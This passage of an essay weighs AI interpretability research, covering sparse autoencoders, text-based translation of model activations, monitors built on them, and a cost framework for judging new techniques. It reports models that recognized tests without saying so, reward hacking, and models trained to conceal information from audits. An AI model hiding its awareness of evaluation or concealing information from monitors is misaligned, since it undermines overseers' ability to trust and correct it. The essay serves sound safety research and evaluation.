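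The team learned more from proxy tasks, which are objective tests tied to a real goal. They choose a task by asking whether success on it would convince you that the goal was closer. They had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' components would cope better with unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models, though they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Much like the count of extra heartbeats in the heart trial, the autoencoders' rebuilding accuracy improved without the expected benefit.

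In December 2025 the team announced that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text was proving easier, and Anthropic had begun to base monitors on such tools, though they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

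One way to translate a model's internal activity into text uses two copies of the model. The first describes a piece of activity in writing, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports using the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

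The criteria lead to quite different judgments of these two lines of work. The search for a complete explanation is meant to produce understanding, and it has produced some, including evidence that models plan ahead. The claim made for the text tools is more modest, that they help people oversee current models, and there is direct evidence for it.

Novelty did not predict usefulness. Sparse autoencoders were the more ambitious idea, but a single direction in Sonnet 4.5's internal activity, which the researchers found by comparing one pair of prompts, worked best for weakening the model's recognition of tests. The text method combines an old design, the autoencoder, with a new requirement that the compressed form be ordinary language.

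We know little about how much optimization these tools can withstand. Training for the text method rewards accurate rebuilding as a proxy for truthful description. In tests on three models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, which is encouraging, but we don't know at what point further training would make them less informative. Developers can also optimize against a monitor unintentionally. Suppose every training run produces a certain fault, and the monitor catches it nine times in ten. A developer who retrains until the monitor finds nothing will need about ten runs and will always end up with a faulty model.

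General gains in capability could make the technique work better or worse. The translator is a copy of the model it explains, so it may improve as models do. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so there is also more to translate. The fairest test would compare a monitor that reads internal activity with an equally capable one that reads only the model's outputs.

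Evidence on whether the gains carry over is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents using their method were better than others at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes simple classifiers that detect reward hacking from internal activity in real time. But in *AuditBench*, tools that read internal activity were slightly harmful on the models trained most strongly against confessing, which most resemble a system that conceals information. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

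The history of other fields is a reason not to write off the search for a complete explanation. In TRACES, undirected research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovations it led to, so a few disappointing years are weak evidence about its eventual value. Some researchers also think the pessimism rests on a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons in an early image model were hard to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to explain how they produce a decision together. But if it is right, researchers have spent years building tools for a smaller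 problem than they thought they had.

A reasonable verdict is that text translation is real progress in auditing current models but is unproven as a safeguard for stronger ones. Sparse autoencoders were also progress, but less than the field's investment in them implied. It is still unclear whether a complete explanation is achievable. Two leading teams have turned away from that goal, but they follow each other's work closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

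Richard Ngo criticized the reasoning behind Google DeepMind's change of direction. He thought that asking how research will pay off within ten years, like using fixed metrics, steers people away from important discoveries. He wanted more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it worked, would let people know so beforehand. Another researcher replied that most progress comes from practical work, and that methods such as monitoring could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure of that in advance. Ngo did not deny this, but he thought it meant relying on luck. The importance of knowing beforehand depends on what somebody is about to do with the technique.

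### What each kind of mistake costs

Anyone judging a technique can make two errors. They can credit an advance that is not real, or dismiss one that is. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, F the cost of crediting it if it is false, and D the cost of dismissing it if it is true. Crediting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and dismissing it has an expected cost of pD, so it is better to credit the claim when

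p > F / (F + D)

The costs in this table are invented, and only the ratio within each row matters.

| Decision | F | D | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funder makes a small first grant | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A researcher tries the idea for two weeks | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| A developer adds a monitor to its other safeguards | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| A funder moves most of its budget to one approach | 6 | 4 | 60% |
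| A developer relies on the monitor alone | 99 | 1 | 99% |

Someone who thinks the claim is 50 percent likely to be true should therefore act on it in the first three cases but not in the last two. People who seem to disagree about whether a technique is an advance may just be facing different decisions.

A failed grant uses up money and some of the researchers' time, while a good idea that nobody funds may stay neglected for years. This is a reason for funders to be generous with small grants, even when only experts can judge the work and they disagree about it. The reason weakens as the sums grow, because further grants to a popular approach increasingly come at the expense of other approaches. Nanda and colleagues thought sparse autoencoders were not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort, though they did not call them useless. A funder can also pay for whichever test is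 missing. An independent attempt to fool a monitor, for example, may be worth more than another project that uses the monitor.

By contrast, a developer about to release a powerful system should demand strong evidence on the hard criteria and give little credit for novelty or for high scores on familiar tests. Carlsmith points out that a developer can try again if a mistake spoils a training run, but a mistake in a safety case might allow a catastrophe that leaves no chance to try again.

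Reaching 99 percent confidence that a technique is a real advance takes more evidence than people might expect. Suppose a real advance passes a certain kind of test 90 percent of the time and a false one passes 20 percent. Starting from 50 percent, one pass raises the probability to 82 percent, and it takes four passes to exceed 99 percent. The four tests have to be independent. If the model recognizes all of them as tests, as Sonnet 4.5 often did, the later passes add almost no evidence.

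The developer may still be right to use a technique that falls far short of this standard. Suppose its existing safeguards miss one dangerous action in 100 and a new monitor misses 30 in 100. The monitor would be a terrible replacement for those safeguards, but adding it to them would reduce the misses to 3 in 1,000 if the two fail independently. It would add nothing if it missed every action that the existing safeguards miss. Refusing to use it because it is unproven would then be a worse mistake than using it, unless having it made the developer careless about everything else. Anthropic's use of text-based monitors fits this reasoning, since it does not treat them as a primary defence.

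A researcher who chooses a project based on a false advance mainly loses time, and can limit how much. Nanda and colleagues advise exploring an open-ended idea for a fixed period (they use about two weeks), then looking for a proxy task that would show whether the insight is real. If they can't find one, they move on. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, which guards against crediting a complicated technique for something a better prompt could do.

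Dropping an idea after two weeks without a measurable result is sensible for one researcher but riskier for a whole field. If everyone does it, nobody will pursue the ideas that need five years. How much a researcher's error matters therefore depends on what other people are working on. When hundreds of people are already improving monitors, one more may add little, and a researcher with a promising way to explain networks completely could reasonably pursue it at much lower odds of success.
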